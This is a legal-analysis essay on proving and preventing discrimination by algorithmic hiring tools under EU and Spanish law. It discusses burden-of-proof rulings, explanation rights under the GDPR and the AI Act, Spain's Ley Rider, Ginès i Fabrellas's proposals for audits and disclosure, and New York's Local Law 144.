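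A narrower version of the proposal would be easier to defend. The burden of proof could shift if the data were biased against the applicant's own group, she met the job's requirements, and the employer would not disclose its pass rates. Spain could also legislate for the broader version, because a recital of the EU's 2006 Gender Equality Directive allows member states to adopt rules of evidence more favourable to claimants. Neither version helps an applicant who has no access to the training data, and an employer that rents its software may not have access either.

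### When the employer refuses to answer

Galina Meister, a Russian systems engineer born in 1961, applied twice to a German company that was looking for an experienced software developer. The company rejected her both times without interviewing her or giving a reason. She suspected discrimination based on her sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked the courts to order the company to produce the file of the person it had hired.

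In *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Meister, a rejected applicant, had no right to find out whether the company had hired someone else. But it added that if an employer refuses to disclose any information, a court may count this towards a presumption of discrimination. The German court could also consider that the company did not dispute Meister's expertise, yet never invited her to an interview.

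A qualified woman rejected by software can ask the company for its pass rates by sex. If it refuses to tell her anything, the ruling lets her use the refusal in court, though only as one factor, and national courts decide how much weight to give it. The Court was considering a refusal of "any access", so a company might protect itself by sending a vague description of its software. The ruling also doesn't help applicants who never suspect discrimination, since they have no reason to ask.

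In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court went further and held that if a pay system is "totally lacking in transparency", the employer must prove that its practice is not discriminatory. Lousada calls it a leading case on evidence, and Salamon quotes the Court's observation that the employer would "be forced to make his system of pay transparent". A scoring tool that nobody outside the company understands seems very similar. However, the burden shifts only if the claimant shows that women earn less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, though she need not identify the criterion that caused the gap. By analogy, a rejected applicant would not need to understand the algorithm, but she would still need the pass rates.

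The Court softened even that requirement in *Schuch-Ghannadan* (2019), which Mealha lists among the rulings on inaccessible evidence. A claimant does not have to produce specific statistics if she has little or no access to them. This ruling is probably the best available answer to Ginès's worry about opacity, though it does not settle what she should offer instead.

The Bologna ruling on how Deliveroo allocated shifts, which Ginès dates 27 November 2020 and Carter 31 December, suggests one way to do this. According to Carter's *Why the algorithmic recruiter discriminates*, the tribunal found it likely that ignoring riders' reasons for cancelling would disadvantage protected groups, so it could infer the disadvantage from the rule. An applicant who learned that a tool penalises career breaks could make the same argument. If the tool combines thousands of signals, there is no such rule to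 cite, and she would need statistics.

Mealha's March 2026 overview of the case law cites no ruling on an algorithm. Its closest precedents for a hiring tool are still *Danfoss*, *Meister* and *Kelly* (2011). In *Kelly*, the Court found no right to see the qualifications of other candidates for a training course.

### Is the first step the hardest?

Ginès i Fabrellas concentrates on the first step, where applicants lack evidence. Carter agrees about direct discrimination, because machine learning prevents claimants from showing that the decision was based on a protected ground. But she thinks the problems with indirect discrimination mainly arise after the burden of proof has shifted, when the employer can use causation as a "quasi-defence".

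Ginès and Carter disagree less than they seem to. Carter's difficulty arises only for a claimant who has already found enough evidence to shift the burden of proof, and Ginès argues that most never will. But Carter is right that better access to statistics would not be enough. In the invented example, the company would immediately argue about qualifications, and the applicant would need the error rates to respond. Opacity can hurt the employer here too, if Rivas Vallejo is right that a justification must include an explanation of the algorithm.

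Grozdanovski treats the rights to an explanation in EU digital law as rights to obtain evidence. The most promising is in the AI Act, which Grozdanovski considers easier to use than its equivalent in data protection law. But neither guarantees automatic disclosure, and Grozdanovski expects the AI Act's version to help mostly where discrimination is already visible, not where the applicant has yet to discover it. Ginès would like employers to have to disclose pass rates routinely, and that disclosure would not depend on anyone first suspecting discrimination.

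Grozdanovski has also proposed giving victims a broader right of access to evidence, based on reading equality law and data protection law together. In return, employers would gain a new defence if they could show that the algorithm had developed the bias by itself. The right of access fits well with Ginès's position, but the defence would undermine it, because indirect discrimination does not require intent and she expects a tool trained on past hiring decisions to develop biases that nobody programmed. The evidence an applicant obtained to show discrimination might also prove the employer's defence.

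## What should employers have to disclose and audit?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Spain's Workers' Statute and the EU AI Act already give applicants or worker representatives some information about hiring tools. Ginès i Fabrellas finds gaps in all three. None makes an employer reveal its pass rates by sex, the evidence she most wants. She therefore wants a specific law on algorithms at work, with compulsory audits and wider duties to inform.

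### What the GDPR offers

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An employer may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Todolí Signes (2021), in *Cambios normativos en la digitalización del trabajo*, argues that a worker's consent is rarely valid because the employer has so much more power, so in practice employers are left with contractual necessity. Even then, the person can ask for a human to intervene, put their case and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 also entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

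In her recruitment article, Ginès i Fabrellas calls this wording vague. She thinks it clearly covers an employer's use of an automated system, the variables and their relative weight, and the consequences for the person. She believes it also covers the training data, and Spain's data protection agency and labour ministry agree, but the GDPR doesn't say so and an employer could dispute it. She adds that these rights apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement and don't cover the results of a tool's decisions.

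### Is a ranking already a decision?

The limit on fully automated decisions matters a lot in recruitment because employers often rank candidates with software and then interview the top-ranked. Ginès argues that the ranking is still a fully automated decision, because no human takes part at that stage.

The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) has reasoned similarly about credit scores. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, a lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that lenders made the actual decisions.

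The Court held that a score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The Court also wanted to close a loophole. If only the lender's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not do so because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

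An employer that rents a scoring tool is in much the same position as the lender. The judgment therefore supports Ginès where a cut-off score decides who gets an interview and nobody reads the CVs below it, but it gives her little support where a recruiter reads every CV and treats the score as one consideration among several. The difficult cases are those in which recruiters could overrule the software but hardly ever do. The phrase "almost all cases" suggests that these depend on how often recruiters follow the score in practice, which an applicant has no way of knowing.

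### How much must the employer explain?

A later judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, deals with the vagueness. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit too poor. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that would not be a concise and intelligible explanation. In the full judgment, available on BAILII, the Court adds that a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it. The Court also suggests that a company could tell the person how much the result would have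 changed with different data.

That could be very useful in recruitment. Suppose a tool gives a nurse 62 points when she needs 65 for an interview, and the hospital has to tell her that she would have scored 71 without a two-year career break. She would then know which rule to challenge. However, a model with thousands of signals allows many such explanations, and the employer chooses which one to give. The hospital could truthfully tell her that another year of experience would have been enough, without mentioning the career break.

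The judgment also makes it harder for companies to withhold explanations on grounds of business secrecy. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law may not impose a general ban on access to trade secrets.

This ruling came after Ginès's article and resolves much of the vagueness she complained about. It doesn't settle the dispute over training data, because the Court describes the right in terms of how a company used the person's own data. It also doesn't give anyone figures on how a tool treats different groups.

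### What Spanish worker representatives can learn

Spain went further in 2021 with the "Ley Rider", a decree mainly about delivery riders. It added article 64.4.d to the Workers' Statute. Under this article, every company, not just delivery platforms, must tell worker representatives the "parameters, rules and instructions" behind algorithms that affect decisions on working conditions or on getting and keeping a job. This applies even if a human makes the final decision.

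Ginès i Fabrellas (2021), in *El derecho a conocer el algoritmo*, called this a pioneering rule in Europe but also a missed opportunity. She objected that representatives learn how an algorithm works but not how it affects hiring, pay or dismissals, and that individual workers get no right to information. Unions had asked for an individual right, but employers had opposed it, citing business secrecy. She found this argument surprising because the GDPR already gave individuals such a right for fully automated decisions.

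Todolí Signes largely agrees about the text of article 64.4.d. He thinks it covers many more cases than article 22 of the GDPR but has weaker effects, because it doesn't prohibit anything or let anyone demand human intervention. It also doesn't require the employer to report individual decisions afterwards or to identify the training data. But he thinks article 64.5 requires more disclosure. It obliges employers to inform and consult the works council about decisions that could significantly change how work is organised, and he argues that meaningful consultation requires adequate information, including on the decisions an algorithm is making and the data behind it.

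In her 2024 trade union slides, Ginès i Fabrellas also treats introducing automated decision systems as a significant change of this kind. That classification is convincing for software that sets shifts or monitors output, but harder to apply to a recruitment tool, which changes who joins the company without necessarily changing how anyone works there.

Representatives also may not be able to pass on what they learn. Ginès notes in the 2021 editorial that the variables may be a trade secret, in which case article 65 obliges representatives to keep them confidential. A works council might therefore discover that a tool penalises career breaks but be unable to tell the women the tool rejected. In her 2024 slides, she also notes that many employers do not comply with article 64.4.

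### What the AI Act adds

Article 13 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, to design them transparently and supply instructions that describe their capabilities and limitations. These instructions go to the employer, not to applicants. Under article 26, employers must tell workers and their representatives that they use such a system. They must also tell anyone about whom the system makes or supports decisions, including applicants. Article 86 lets a person ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, if the decision significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

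Article 86 is wider than the GDPR in that it also covers decisions in which the software only assisted a human. Ginès i Fabrellas still calls the Act partial because it does not specify what information employers must provide, and it entitles worker representatives to know that a system exists but not how it works.

In the slides for her June 2026 lecture, *Artificial Intelligence and Gender Equality*, Ginès i Fabrellas (2026) adds that the Act contains no duty to audit and only "limited impact assessments". Article 27 requires an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, but mainly from public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems. An ordinary private employer doesn't have to do one. Developers must check their data for bias and assess whether a recruitment tool complies with the Act, but they can do this without an outside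 inspector.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, including articles 13, 26 and 27. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for tools of this kind, until December 2027 at the latest. Under that timetable, a private employer would not yet have to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system.

### What Ginès would make employers reveal

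Ginès's proposed law would cover every automated decision at work, including those with human involvement. Her list of what employers must disclose follows a guide that Spain's labour ministry published in 2022:

- **Use:** which technology the employer uses, for which decisions, and how far qualified people take part in them.
- **Workings:** the kinds of profile the system creates and the one it assigned to the person, its variables and rules, the training data, the error rates, and any audits or impact assessments.
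- **Consequences:** what the decision could mean for getting a job, keeping it, or working conditions.

The list includes error rates but not pass rates by sex, and she doesn't say that employers must break the error rates down by group. The figures she values most would therefore come mainly from the audit.

| | Who receives information | Decisions covered | Training data | Outcomes by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
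| GDPR, articles 13–15 | The applicant | Fully automated | Disputed | No |
| Workers' Statute, article 64.4.d | Worker representatives | Any that an algorithm affects | Not expressly | No |
| AI Act, articles 26 and 86 | Applicants, workers and representatives | Those using high-risk systems | No | No |
| Ginès's proposal | Workers and representatives | All automated, even with human involvement | Yes | Through the audit |

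Ginès i Fabrellas wants independent audits before an employer uses a system and periodically afterwards. Employers would have to give the results to worker representatives. Repeating the audits makes sense because an audit before use can test a tool only on past or invented applications. Actual pass rates can be measured only once people have applied, and they can change when the developer updates the model or different people start applying.

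### From bans to a European law

Ginès used to ask for more prohibitions. In an earlier article for a general audience, Esade reports that she wanted to ban opaque algorithms at work, introduce external audits, and keep facial and emotion recognition out of employment. In the conclusions of her 2024 article and 2026 slides, she no longer calls for a ban on opaque algorithms. That seems wise, since a strict ban would rule out most modern machine learning, including language models, whether or not a tool discriminated.

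Part of what she demanded on emotion recognition has since become law. Since February 2025, article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data such as their face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines apply this to job candidates too. The ban would cover interview software that claims to detect enthusiasm in a candidate's expression, but not software that scores only what the candidate says. It does not cover facial recognition itself.

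In the 2024 union course, Ginès i Fabrellas also recommended collective agreements. Unions could negotiate a duty to audit, as well as which variables a system uses, which technology the employer may use, and what information it must provide. In 2021, Todolí had also named collective bargaining as the next step. An agreement can be more specific than a statute and can be reached without waiting for parliament. But it depends on a union with enough bargaining power, and the union may prefer to use that power to negotiate its members' pay rather than fairer recruitment.

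By June 2026, Ginès i Fabrellas was backing an EU law on algorithmic management, the use of software to direct or make decisions about workers. She described the GDPR as a solid framework "surpassed by reality" and called the 2024 Platform Work Directive, which covers people who work through apps such as Uber, a good starting point. Article 10 of that directive requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated systems, including on equal treatment, every two years and to involve worker representatives. This is close to her audit, but it isn't independent because the platform carries out the evaluation itself.

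Few EU countries have written even this model into national law. They had until 2 December 2026 to implement the directive, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, as Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. Spain missed the deadline, although its "Ley Rider" had anticipated part of the directive. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published work plans.

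In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a directive on algorithmic management for workers in general. The Commission is now preparing a Quality Jobs Act with a chapter on the subject. According to *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026), Commission executive vice-president Roxana Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December 2026. Parliament and the member states would still have to negotiate it.

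Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to require risk assessments and independent human review, and to keep employers responsible for software they buy. They also want collective bargaining over the introduction and design of these systems, because representatives who hear about a system shortly before it is installed have no real influence. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers improved job quality and kept the productivity gains. This result is encouraging for Ginès's approach, though the experiment involved existing employees, not job applicants.

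### Who would speak for applicants?

Applicants have no vote for the works council, which represents people who already work for the company. Those employees may have little reason to object to a tool that favours candidates like themselves. Ginès could point out that article 64.4.d already covers access to employment, so representatives are supposed to look at recruitment under Spanish law. But her proposal would be stronger if it gave applicants the audit results directly.

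Public equality bodies could also act for them. Biagiotti (2026), in *The impact of Artificial Intelligence systems on vulnerable workers*, sees these bodies as the link between anti-discrimination law and the AI Act because they recently gained stronger powers. An equality body could compare audits from many companies and notice a pattern that no single applicant would see.

In Spain, companies with fewer than six workers have no statutory representatives, and those with six to ten have one only if the workers vote for it. The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to inform workers directly where there are no representatives, and a general law could do the same. Small firms also receive few applications, so it would be better to audit each vendor's product across all its customers, which would also spread the cost.

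Few employers know applicants' ethnic origin, and article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits processing such data. It allows exceptions for explicit consent and for laws that serve a substantial public interest, so Ginès's proposed law could authorise the collection, with safeguards. Auditors could also give the tool pairs of CVs that differ only in the candidate's name or country of birth. This needs no data on real applicants' origins, but it would miss bias that works through other facts, such as an applicant's address.

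### What happened in New York

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which allows employers to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary comparing results by sex and by race or ethnicity, and notify candidates before using the tool on them. An audit may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which can provide a larger sample and reduce costs.

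Compliance appears to be poor. For *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, who found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Employers that posted neither did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

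The audits also don't have to cover age or disability, and the law sets no minimum result for a tool. A company can publish an audit that shows a large gap between men and women and keep using the tool, although it may then face a discrimination claim.

Ginès's proposal avoids one of these weaknesses because it would apply however much a human took part in the decision. It would also give each audit to worker representatives, who could notice if one never arrived. But it wouldn't make the results public. New York does, so a rejected applicant there can read them without asking the employer or belonging to its workforce.
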